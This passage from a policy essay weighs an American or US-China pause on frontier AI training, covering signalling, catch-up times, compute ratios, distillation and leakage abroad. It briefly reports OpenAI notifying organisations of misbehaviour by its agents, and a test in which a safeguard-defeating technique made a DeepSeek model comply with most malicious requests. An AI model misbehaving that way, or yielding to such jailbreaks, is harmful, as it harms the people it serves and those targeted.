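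Distrust would make the opening more tempting. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao argues that talk of a race encourages officials to treat even precautionary measures as strategic moves, and that well-meant proposals for cooperation meet the same suspicion. She recommends small practical steps, such as joint exercises on system failures and technical exchanges on safety testing, because she thinks sweeping agreements may be unrealistic. A moratorium would be a much larger step. Zhou Mi, a researcher at an academy of trade and economics whom Qi also interviewed, says that Americans expect other countries to treat them as they would treat others. Chinese officials who would exploit a rival's halt will likewise wonder what the United States is hiding if it pauses.

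Cold War history may not persuade China to answer an American pause. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, Mark Beall recalls a meeting in Beijing where he mentioned how many years Washington and Moscow took to start coordinating on nuclear weapons after the Cuban crisis. His Chinese counterpart replied that this "did not end well" for the Soviets. This is a single remark by an unnamed person, reported in an opinion column. But it is a fair warning to Americans who cite Gorbachev's concessions as a model, since he made most of the large unilateral cuts and the state he led no longer exists.

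China's economic plans focus mainly on spreading AI. Its diplomats offer to help other countries build AI capacity, and its companies give away models that anyone can adapt. A halt in frontier training would not affect most of this, since people could keep using existing models. It would do more harm to the domestic chip industry, because a young chip industry needs demanding customers and frontier laboratories are among the most demanding. Bessent says that Chinese companies have ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips they can buy under licence, because China is trying to build its own.

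Finally, if both countries stopped today, America would stay ahead for as long as the pause lasted. Xin made this complaint politely in the remark about locking in advantages, and Ma told Chen outright that the United States would not constrain China's progress.

### Threatening to slow China down

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) think China will never accept a pacing deal that leaves it "permanently in second place". They conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling", or holding back China's AI progress, unless China agrees to a mutual deal. This is a harder line than they took in 2025, when they argued that near-parity gave both countries enough reason to call off the race.

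In Gan's illustrative payoffs, once America has stopped, China gets 3.2 by racing on and 2.5 by stopping too. Throttling would therefore have to reduce China's payoff from racing by more than 0.7 for stopping to be the better choice. If Beijing saw only a 50% chance that Washington would carry out the threat, the reduction would have to exceed 1.4, nearly half of what racing alone is worth.

The threat also has to depend on what China does. If Washington restricts chips whether or not China cooperates, as it did in the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the restrictions give China no reason to stop. America would need to hold some measures in reserve or offer to lift existing ones, and China would have to believe its promises of relief. America's leverage will also shrink as China learns to make better chips, though if Bessent is right about the gap, that will take some time.

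The obvious objection is that a threat would undo the reassurance. A government that wanted to dominate China would gladly hold it back, so the threat makes the pause look worse. Suppose China sees a 25% chance that America is restrained, and thinks a restrained government and an exploitative one are equally likely to halt training. If an exploitative government would always add a threat and a restrained one would do so half the time, a halt that came with a threat should lower China's estimate to about 14%, leaving America less trusted than before the pause.

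I think this objection is right about goodwill, but it does less damage to a pause as a signal that the government fears the technology. A government that believed frontier training might kill everyone would have every reason to stop its own laboratories and press foreign ones to stop. "We have stopped because this is dangerous, and we will make it hard for you to continue" is at least a coherent message. Chinese officials would still have to believe that the United States had stopped because of the danger, and in September they mostly thought American warnings were a cover for making it hard for China to continue.

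Goldstein and Salib's premise is also a weaker argument against a unilateral moratorium than it might seem. China's objection to second place applies to a mutual freeze, which would preserve the ranking. If America stopped alone, China could catch up, and a mutual pause would then no longer leave it behind. Beijing might find that deal easier to sign. But American critics of a moratorium fear that China would catch up, and nothing would oblige it to stop once it had.

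### If China stopped first

If Beijing ordered its laboratories to halt, Washington would probably be no more trusting than Beijing was in September. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* judges that the Chinese government has little willingness to make or abide by robust international commitments on AI safety. Some American politicians, including Senator Ted Cruz, already suspect China of running an undercover campaign to turn Americans against AI so that it can win the race. They would easily fit a Chinese pause into that theory.

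American officials could also attribute a Chinese halt to a shortage of chips. Bessent has said that China is many years behind. A follower with a 12% chance of winning gives up much less by stopping than a leader with an 88% chance does, so the same halt would be a weaker signal coming from China. Because the Chinese government could keep training models in secret, American intelligence agencies would want to see inside data centres before believing that it had stopped.

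A Chinese halt that inspectors could confirm would be useful even if nobody in Washington believed it was sincere. It would remove Bessent's stated reason for refusing to pause, which is that China won't, and he would have to accept a pause or find another reason. Trump already gave one in September, when he said America would not be "putting on brakes" because it was so far ahead. A Chinese halt would increase that lead.

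## How quickly would a rival catch up?

If China kept training after an American halt, the United States would have to restart before it lost the lead. The time available depends partly on the raw lead, which is the number of months since the United States was where China is now. But a follower that has been copying the leader runs out of things to copy as it gets closer, so it slows down. Its catch-up time, the number of months it needs to catch up with a leader that has stopped, can therefore be much longer than the raw lead.

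### Why a six-month lead could last a year

Gan divides the follower's monthly progress into two parts. Its own research adds a fixed amount, *a*. Diffusion, which includes everything it gains from the leader's published work, released models, stolen secrets and departing staff, closes a fixed share, *d*, of whatever gap remains. If the gap is *G* when the leader stops, three steps give the catch-up time:

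1. When the remaining gap is *g*, it shrinks by *a* + *dg* a month. That equals *d*(*g* + *a*/*d*), so the quantity *g* + *a*/*d* shrinks at the constant rate *d*.
2. Anything that shrinks at a constant rate *d* falls to e^(−*dt*) of its starting size after *t* months. The quantity therefore falls from *G* + *a*/*d* to (*G* + *a*/*d*)e^(−*dt*).
3. The follower draws level when *g* is zero, which leaves only *a*/*d*. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for *t* gives a catch-up time of ln(1 + *dG*/*a*) / *d*.

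The gap can be measured in months of the leader's progress at full speed. Suppose a follower six months behind had been keeping pace by gaining 0.2 months of progress each month from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion. Diffusion then closes 0.8/6, or about 13%, of the gap each month, and the follower would catch up in ln(1 + 0.8/0.2) / 0.133, or about 12 months.

| Months after the halt | Gap left | Follower's monthly progress | Share from diffusion |
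|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 1.00 | 80% |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.67 | 70% |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.45 | 55% |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.30 | 34% |
| 12 | 0.0 | 0.20 | 1% |

The rival closes more than two-thirds of the gap in the first six months and the rest in the next six. If it had relied entirely on its own research, it would not have slowed down and would have caught up in six months.

### Slowing down without stopping

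Suppose the leader slows to a constant speed *v*. Each month the gap *g* grows by *v* and shrinks by *a* + *dg*, where *a* is the speed of the follower's own research and *dg* is additional progress proportional to the gap. If *v* is at least *a*, the gap settles at (*v* − *a*)/*d* and the follower never overtakes the leader. If *v* is less than *a*, the follower eventually overtakes unless the leader reaches its goal first.

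In the example above, if the leader ran at half speed, its lead would shrink from 6 and level off near 2.25. At a tenth of full speed, it would lose the lead after about 16 months. Even at half speed, the leader could later stop completely for only about 7 months, instead of 12, before losing its lead.

Gan also runs a fuller model in which compute doubles every six months and better AI speeds up research. At full speed, the leader in this model puts half of its compute into making models more capable. It could cut that share to 0.86% and never lose the lead. If it cuts the share to 0.5% and puts a quarter of its compute into safety research, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. A leader close to 0.86% stays ahead but has almost no time to react to a surprise. At 5%, it always has at least four and a half months to react.

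These results would let America slow almost to a halt, but Gan warns that the numbers "describe a scenario; they are not estimates of national capabilities". The six-month lag and the twelve-month catch-up time are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. For both to hold, 80% of the follower's progress must come from diffusion. With a four-month lag, that share would be 94%, and with an eight-month lag, 58%. So the formula shows how heavily China would have to depend on America for catching up to take a year, but can't show that it would take that long.

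### How far behind are Chinese models?

Recent estimates of the raw lead mostly range from three to eight months. According to Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one capability index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

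Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) said it had "all but erased" the American lead, citing a front-end coding test in which it beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the new gap at a couple of weeks, and reported that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute thought K3 had overturned the usual estimate of six to eight months. But the newsletter writer thezvi guessed in *On Kimi K3* that the model was six months behind, and certainly no fewer than four, partly because it probably does better on benchmarks than in practice.

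Government testers at UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 performed significantly below the most recent frontier models on hacking tasks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). UK AISI had earlier estimated that open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

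A newer figure comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which counts the days open models take to match proprietary models' earlier scores. On 3 December, Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind.

How far behind a rival appears depends heavily on the test. When K3.1 Pro came out on 24 October, the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked it fourth in the world (佘, 2026, *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*). Artificial Analysis then revised its index, adding real software engineering, scientific research and more unpublished questions. By December K3.1 Pro was twelfth, with 47 points to 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (祁, 2026, *美国大模型为何再度领先？*). New American models released in between explain some of the fall, but 祁, an AI entrepreneur, thinks the harder test also exposed a weakness that older tests had missed in the long, independent work that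 now matters most.

The 2.7% gap in Stanford's AI Index was down from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). These scores also don't show how long the remaining gap would take to close.

All these comparisons leave out models that outsiders can't test. In April, for example, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, according to the company's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China. Unreleased American models make the true gap larger than the public one. Anthropic thinks Chinese laboratories are also starting to keep their best models proprietary, which would hide some of their progress, but if they are behind, they have less progress to hide.

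Chinese developers can't distil an unreleased American model, so they would have to steal it or match it through their own work. But a moratorium that covered only training would let American companies keep releasing models they had already built, and each release would give Chinese developers a better model to learn from.

### How much of China's progress is borrowed?

America's raw lead over China is measured while both countries are advancing. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) points out that what matters for pacing is how large the gap would be if America slowed down. It distinguishes between the capabilities China builds with its own compute, talent and data and those it derives from the United States. Channels for the latter include distillation, smuggled chips, espionage, returning researchers, purchased training environments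 and the use of American models as research tools.

Of these, distillation would fade as China caught up, because a student model has little to learn from a teacher it has nearly matched. But a smuggled chip works just as well when the gap is small, so it belongs in *a*, the term in Gan's formula for the follower's own research. If much of what China takes from America is hardware, an American halt would slow China less than the word "borrowed" suggests.

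Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) looks at how laboratories with a tenth of the compute stay close to the leaders. One way is distillation, which trains a model on another model's answers and passes on some skills much better than others. The paper's best evidence on this comes from DeepSeek's R1, whose answers researchers used to train much smaller models. One with 7 billion parameters, against the 37 billion that R1 uses at a time, scored 92.8% on a mathematics test where R1 scored 97.3%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it scored 49.1% and R1 scored 71.5%.

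Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, needs little data. About 4 billion tokens (fragments of text) of R1's answers can teach a smaller model, while the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation cuts the compute a laboratory needs severalfold, but by less than a factor of ten. A laboratory usually still has to run its own large-scale trial and error to build a model that can reason across many kinds of task.

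Ideas also spread without distillation. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-folding system, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, sometimes with far less compute. Tighter security couldn't have entirely prevented this, because part of what they learned was that such systems could be built. Even a laboratory that understood a new method immediately might still need three months to train a model with it.

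There is also good evidence of independent Chinese work. DeepSeek developed multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while running, and GRPO, a training method that compares several answers to the same question. Moonshot attributes K3's progress to its own designs, including a new optimiser and a hybrid form of attention. Borrowing runs in both directions. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models. If Chinese open models overtook American ones during a pause, American laboratories could learn from those models when they restarted.

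This autumn provided a rough natural experiment on whether Chinese developers can advance without distilling American models. After K3 appeared, American companies strengthened their defences against distillation. For more than two months Chinese developers released only lighter, cheaper models, and sceptics concluded that they could no longer advance without copying. 佘 presents the subsequent release of K3.1 Pro as a direct counterexample. It is evidence that Chinese progress isn't all distillation, but Moonshot could have gathered data before the defences improved, or got round them, and one model doesn't establish a trend. 祁, writing six weeks later, thinks the American effort to limit diffusion is forcing Chinese companies to rely more on their own compute, data and training methods.

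*America First* proposes measuring how much of each foreign release depends on the public capabilities of American models. Without that measurement, analysts can only calculate catch-up times for a range of possibilities. The table applies Gan's formula to a follower that had been keeping pace before the halt.

| Raw lead | No diffusion | 50% diffusion | 80% diffusion | 90% diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
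| 3 months | 3.0 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 7.7 |
| 6 months | 6.0 | 8.3 | 12.1 | 15.4 |
| 8 months | 8.0 | 11.1 | 16.1 | 20.5 |

Depending on which of these estimates it used, a government could conclude that it had three months before a rival caught up, or more than a year and a half. Planning on the longer estimate would be reckless, particularly because the lead could shrink during the halt if idle American researchers took their knowledge abroad.

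### Nine to one in compute

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis from the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that most of this debate focuses on America's research lead when its compute lead matters more. America is a few months ahead in research, but it has about nine times as much AI compute, and that advantage would take years to erase. Parrack therefore thinks America can pace frontier development without falling behind while its companies continue to deploy AI.

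Extra compute speeds up research with diminishing returns, because research is hard to divide among many parallel experiments. One leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates would make its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. That is close to the square root of 3.5, consistent with Gan's assumption that quadrupling research compute doubles the pace. The American laboratory could therefore match the Chinese laboratory's pace with about 29% of its research compute and use the rest for safety and security.

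The rest of the compute would also be useful for running models. Suppose China has 1 unit of compute and America 9, and each spends half a unit on research. America then has 8.5 units left to run them and China 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. Parrack argues that even with models of equal quality, America could field several AI defenders for every Chinese attacker and still have more AI workers everywhere else.

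Pacing might not even delay development much. OpenAI has lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and it has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. If a steadier pace prevented such setbacks, the time saved would offset some of the delay. That is plausible for modest pacing, but nothing suggests that accidents waste enough time to offset a halt of many months.

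Parrack's argument is much weaker as a defence of a complete halt. A laboratory that has stopped research gets no research speed from its chips. It keeps its advantage in deployment and can restart quickly, but until it does, the follower closes the gap as fast as its own work and diffusion allow.

The compute figures also cast doubt on Gan's twelve months. In Gan's baseline, the follower's own research proceeds only as fast as 1.7% of the leader's compute would allow. China has about 11% of America's compute nationally, and a leading Chinese laboratory has about 29% of its American counterpart's. Gan tries some stronger followers, keeping the six-month lag the same:

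| Follower's own research, as a share of the leader's compute | Catch-up time |
|---|---|
| 1.7% (baseline) | 12.0 months |
| About 7% | 9.1 months |
| About 18% | 7.6 months |
| About 50%, with no diffusion | 6.0 months |
| 100%, with no diffusion | 4.4 months |

On these numbers, a six-month lead over China would last six to nine months. If America slowed down, it would need to keep using 11% to 29% of its current research compute to stay ahead indefinitely. That is far more than the 1.7% implied by Gan's baseline, but it would still allow a substantial slowdown.

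### Three ways the compute lead could fail

Parrack considers three ways this advantage might fail. One is that China might pool its compute when America couldn't. If one American laboratory had 3.5 times the compute of each of four equal Chinese laboratories, the four combined would have slightly more than the American one. In the last row of the table, a follower six months behind with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months. Washington could restore the nine-to-one ratio by allowing American companies to pool their compute too. But if a law made each company slow down separately while competition rules prevented pooling, each would face the combined Chinese laboratories alone.

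Export controls might also fail. The advantage has been smaller than nine to one before. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave the United States 77% of total capacity and China 12%, or about six to one. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, for the compute each country would add in 2026. The table combines those projections with the figures above and treats research speed as the square root of compute.

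| Compute ratio | What it describes | American research speed, relative to Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| 31 to 1 | New compute in 2026, without smuggling | 5.6 |
| 10 to 1 | New compute in 2026, with smuggling at its usual rate | 3.2 |
| 9 to 1 | National totals | 3.0 |
| 3.5 to 1 | One leading laboratory in each country | 1.9 |
| 2 to 1 | New compute in 2026, if America sold China advanced chips | 1.4 |

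Smuggling and chip sales can therefore change the balance more than a moderate slowdown would. Prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres. China can't yet replace these chips with domestic ones. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecasts that Chinese chipmaking will still be behind in 2027 and 2028.

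Security matters at least as much as chips. If China could steal a finished model, it would immediately erase much or all of the American lead, and Parrack says the leading laboratories are not on course to keep out a determined state. Pacing would give them time to improve their security. In Gan's baseline, halving diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5.

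Finally, America might lose its lead by accident. A government that believed it was eight months ahead when it was really three could easily wait too long. The estimates above differ by about five months, and Chinese laboratories don't publish everything they have. America might still regain the lead after being overtaken. In one of Gan's simulations, the leader pauses for three years and the follower passes it, but the leader still finishes first, less than four months after restarting. It recovers because the follower has nobody to copy once it is ahead, and the follower's own research is only 13% as fast as the leader's. With a more realistic Chinese research effort, America would have much less chance of recovering.

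### The case for keeping the lead

Anthropic wants to use the same advantage in compute to widen the lead. *2028*, which it published in May, argues that tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Compute lets laboratories run more experiments, which produce better methods, and the resulting models help to build their successors. On this view an early lead compounds, so a country that gives up a few months now could lose far more later.

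The company mainly fears what the Chinese government would do with the best models. It expects AI to make repression cheaper by replacing the people who now carry it out, and it notes that new capabilities in hacking or autonomous targeting can be deployed within weeks. If a Chinese laboratory had built something like Mythos Preview first, Beijing would have been the first to use its ability to find and exploit software flaws.

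Anthropic also thinks a close race would make AI less safe, because companies would rush releases and governments would hesitate to regulate. It reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results by last year. In a CAISI test using a common technique for defeating safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These are serious reasons not to want China to lead, but Anthropic would gain commercially from the restrictions it recommends.

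The safety argument is a clearer case for having a lead than for never using any of it. A company that is far ahead has time for more testing, but its models become safer only if it slows down to do it. Dario Amodei accepted this in his September essay, which combined pacing with the chip controls and distillation measures in *2028*. Parrack also recommends using some of the lead to improve safety and security. Anthropic's case is mainly an argument against a halt long enough for China to catch up.

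How much a country loses by such a halt depends on when it happens. In Gan's model, the leader takes 18 months at full speed to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. It covers the first half of that distance in about 15 months and the second half in three. Near the end, a rival six months behind would be less than halfway there. Thezvi said of Kimi K3's lag that it was "less months than before, but the months are denser now". If AI research keeps accelerating, a six-month lead will be worth much more in a year than it is today, and Washington will find it harder to give up.

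## Would researchers, money and data centres move abroad?

The catch-up times above assume that China's own research would continue at the same speed after an American halt. It would speed up if researchers, investors or chips left America for China, or if Chinese companies won customers from American companies that could no longer offer anything new. If a follower is six months behind and gets half its progress from diffusion, making its own research 20% faster would cut its catch-up time from 8.3 months to 7.3, and doubling the speed would cut it to 4.9.

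### Counting what leaks

The leakage rate is the increase in an activity abroad caused by restricting it at home, divided by the reduction at home. If American laboratories stop using 100 units of compute for frontier training, and foreign laboratories use 20 more than they otherwise would have, the leakage rate is 20%. If 15 of those 20 units are in Britain and the Gulf and 5 are in China, the leakage rate to China is 5%.

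The words "than they otherwise would have" mean that leakage is measured against what would have happened without the moratorium. Economists who study climate policy use the same ratio, and *Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?* (Branger and Quirion, 2014) measures both changes against a scenario without the policy. By that standard, a Chinese laboratory that trained exactly the models it had already planned would add nothing to leakage, even if it overtook America by doing so. Leakage could even be negative, because Chinese laboratories would have fewer new American models to learn from.

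Leakage can happen through relocation or replacement. In relocation, the same people, chips or companies continue their work abroad, as when an American laboratory moves a training run from Texas to Abu Dhabi. In replacement, foreign rivals expand to take their place. Visas and export controls can slow relocation, but replacement can happen without anything crossing a border, for example when a Chinese laboratory raises more money because its American competitors have stopped.

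### Researchers

Most researchers at a halted laboratory could stay and work on safety, on products or on making existing models cheaper to run. Anyone determined to keep training frontier models would need a visa, a foreign employer with enough chips and probably a family willing to move. More of them would leave if they expected the halt to last for years.

Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, followed up 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019 and had papers accepted that year at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had left for Chinese companies or universities, and three were elsewhere. The 87 stayed despite visa delays, a pandemic and prosecutions of Chinese scientists, so they had strong reasons to stay. But frontier AI work was legal in America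 throughout, and a moratorium would remove that reason.

A few departures can also matter a lot. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, went home and founded Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models.

Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* traced more than 10,000 researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2025. It found 41% working in China and 34% in the United States, whereas in 2022 the United States led by 46% to 27%. Much of the change comes from Chinese researchers staying at home. Of those with a first degree from China, 69% now work there, up from 57%. The United States keeps 89% of its graduates and employs 2,145 more of the sampled researchers than earned their first degrees there. Many of its best researchers could therefore return to another country. The sample includes many academics who never work on frontier models, so it is a poor count of the people a moratorium would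 affect.

China may not need researchers to return from abroad. *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline* (Hsiao, 2026) describes a Hoover Institution and Stanford study, which found that the country now produces frontier-model researchers who have never trained, worked or published abroad. If Chinese laboratories expanded by hiring these researchers, that would be replacement, and American visa rules could not prevent it.

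Visa rules would slow some researchers' moves abroad and push others to leave. A foreigner whose right to stay in America depends on a job might have to leave if the laboratory cut staff. Replacing that person later could be expensive, since the Trump administration has proposed a $103,265 fee on new H-1B visas for skilled workers (Stan, 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*). *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) cites Li, an analyst at the Singapore institute RSIS, who thinks elite researchers and founders may still be able to cross borders while students and mid-career engineers find it harder. If Li is right, a moratorium would be less effective, because elite researchers know the most about frontier training.

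Washington could also forbid Americans to do this work abroad. In October 2022 it barred US citizens and permanent residents from supporting advanced chipmaking in China without a licence. A similar rule for frontier training would stop some Americans from leaving, but it would not bind a Chinese citizen who went home.

### Money

Investors pay for frontier training because they expect to profit from the resulting models. If American laboratories couldn't train new ones, the money could go into running existing models, leave AI or go abroad.

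Much of the money and many of the data centres would probably stay. America's biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year, out of almost $1 trillion worldwide, according to *The Compute Coalition* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI, so a training halt would leave the main use of these clusters intact.

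American investors would also have trouble funding Chinese laboratories. A US Treasury rule that took effect in January 2025 barred Americans from investing in Chinese companies that develop the largest models. Those laboratories are short of advanced chips too, which extra money doesn't easily fix. Investors could more easily back a new laboratory in Paris or Abu Dhabi, though it would start far behind.

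### Data centres and chips

An American company that wanted to train abroad would need a site with enough power, chips it could legally use there and time to get everything working. Few such sites exist. According to Epoch AI, the United States had about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance in May 2025 and China had 15%, leaving about 10% for everyone else. Little of that 10% is idle. *AI data centers are taking over new capacity* (Cawley, 2026) reports that AI companies are taking new data-centre capacity as soon as builders finish it.

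Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* counts almost 24 GW of planned gigawatt-scale projects outside the United States, China and Europe. By comparison, 40 campuses already in an advanced stage of construction should deliver more than 24 GW in 2027 alone, according to *Datacenters 2027* by Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis.

Plans for data centres also run ahead of power supply. IT Business Net's *Gigawatts Are Announced. Megawatts Must Be Energized* (2026) argues that 467 megawatts is the figure to watch in Saudi Arabia, rather than the much larger headline numbers. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA, Four Partners Plan 200,000+ GPUs in Israel by 2030* (2026), Nvidia and four partners intend to install more than 200,000 GPUs in Israel by 2030, but grid limits, including a proposed cap of 200 megawatts per site, may determine how quickly they can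 do so. If a company began planning a foreign site on the day an American halt started, the halt might end before the site opened.

China would struggle to fill the gap quickly with its own hardware. In July it had only three of the world's 60 or so largest AI data centres (Liang 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own chips, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the largest American data centre (Epoch AI, *AI data centers*).

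A halt could still help foreign buyers by freeing up chips. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) points out that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, so buyers everywhere compete for the same supply. If American laboratories bought less of it, foreign ones would get their chips sooner or more cheaply. Carbon leakage works in a similar way, because when some countries burn less fuel, its price falls and others burn more. Export controls would keep most of these chips out of China, but the United States would have to extend the controls to keep the chips from British or Gulf laboratories. The effect would be small if American companies kept buying chips to run their existing models.

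The United States could also apply a moratorium to American companies wherever they train AI models. American and Chinese companies operate more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations around the world use for AI work, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Covering American companies abroad would therefore rule out many of the obvious places to move training, all of which would remain available if the moratorium applied only on American soil.

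### Headquarters and customers

A laboratory could try to escape a moratorium by becoming a foreign company. It would still need chips, staff and, in most cases, American customers, all of which give Washington some leverage over it. Officials could also treat sending a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) abroad as an export. They have already applied export controls to Anthropic's models this year.

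Moving work between offices would be much easier than relocating the company. A company with researchers in London could have them run the next training job there without changing its address or telling its customers. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reports mixed evidence on this kind of shift within firms in the case of carbon.

Customers would have little reason to leave at first, because the models they use would keep working. They would start to switch once foreign models became clearly better, and their payments would help foreign laboratories buy more compute. But American companies that build on Chinese open models can run them in an American data centre without paying the developer for access, so a Chinese developer such as Moonshot could gain many American users but little American revenue.

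### When China banned Bitcoin mining

China's June 2021 ban on Bitcoin mining is the best-documented case of a computing industry moving abroad to escape a national ban. Bitcoin miners run specialised computers that compete to add entries to the currency's public ledger and earn new coins for doing so. The network's total computing power fell to 57 exahashes (57 billion billion guesses) per second on 27 June and had almost fully recovered by December, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022).

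The Cambridge centre estimates miners' locations using data from mining pools, which are groups of miners who combine their efforts. The table uses the centre's figures, along with China's June share from CoinDesk's *China Can’t Seem to Stop Bitcoin Mining* (2022).

| Reported computing power (exahashes per second) | June 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 41 | 0 | 40 |
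| United States | 26 | 43 | 71 |
| Everywhere else | 53 | 78 | 77 |

Between June and August, reported mining fell by 41 exahashes per second in China and rose by 42 elsewhere, a leakage rate of just over 100%. But in September, Chinese mining reappeared at 30 exahashes per second, and nobody could have built that much hidden capacity in a month. The Cambridge centre thinks many miners had never left, but had disguised their location with foreign proxy servers during the crackdown and later felt safe enough to use local ones. Much of the apparent move abroad therefore probably didn't happen, and by January the ban had barely reduced reported Chinese mining from its June level.

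Measuring from June overstates the ban's effect, though. Rauchs (2021) found in *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* that China's share was already dropping sharply before the crackdown. American mining was also growing quickly by then, so the ban didn't cause all the growth abroad.

Frontier training should leak abroad less readily than Bitcoin mining. A miner can put machines in a shed with cheap electricity, while a frontier run needs a huge number of closely connected chips. The Bitcoin network also pays out the same number of coins however many miners there are, so each one who stops makes mining more profitable for the rest. Nothing in AI guarantees replacement in the same way. A site big enough for frontier training is also much harder to hide than a few hundred scattered machines.

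In other ways the comparison understates the risk. Few governments considered Bitcoin mining strategically important, whereas several would pay to attract a leading AI laboratory. China's ban also benefited its main rival most, since the American share of mining rose from about 22% in June to 35% in August.

Kazakhstan's experience with Bitcoin mining shows how power supply limits relocation. Miners leaving China helped raise Kazakhstan's share of the world's mining to 18% by August 2021. Repeated power cuts followed, the government raised taxes and acted against unregistered miners, and by January 2022 the country's share had fallen to 13%.

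### American limits on stem-cell research

In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research to existing cell lines. To measure the effect, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, counted later papers that cited 16 early stem cell articles, and compared American with foreign authors. They did the same for 51 early articles on RNA interference, a technique for switching off genes, which American scientists had pioneered at about the same time and which the policy didn't affect. Anything that affected American science in general should show up in both fields, so they could attribute the remaining difference between the fields to the policy.

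In 2002–03, American stem-cell output was 59% lower, relative to foreign output, than the comparison predicted. In 2004–07 the shortfall was 29%, and by 2007 it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Researchers at elite universities led the recovery, apparently by finding other funding. The shortfall was also smaller for Americans who worked with foreign partners.

America's 59% gap could arise because Americans did less, foreigners did more, or both, so it isn't a leakage rate. Furman and colleagues found no statistically significant change in worldwide stem-cell output relative to the comparison field. The study therefore doesn't show that foreigners made up for the lost American work.

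The policy was also much milder than a moratorium. It restricted one source of money, and scientists with private donors could carry on. A ban on frontier training would apply whoever was paying, so American laboratories couldn't recover by finding new funders. The foreign partnerships are a warning that researchers can contribute to projects abroad without appearing in the migration figures. But foreign stem-cell scientists could expand far more easily than foreign AI developers could, because a university can set up a stem-cell laboratory without a power station.

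### What carbon models predict

Economists have made hundreds of estimates of how much emissions would rise abroad if some countries cut theirs. In the 25 studies that Branger and Quirion combined, typical leakage rates ran from 5% to 25%, with a mean of 14%, when countries didn't also tax the carbon in imports. Chen and colleagues found a wider range in 25 modelling studies of emissions trading, from −8% to 90%, with a mean of 27%.

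These are predictions. Studies done after schemes began have found that investment moved away from the European Union's scheme and from Chinese pilot schemes, but that effects on trade in goods were mixed. This makes sense for heavy equipment, because a company with a working plant has reason to keep using it and build the next one elsewhere. AI companies might treat data centres the same way.

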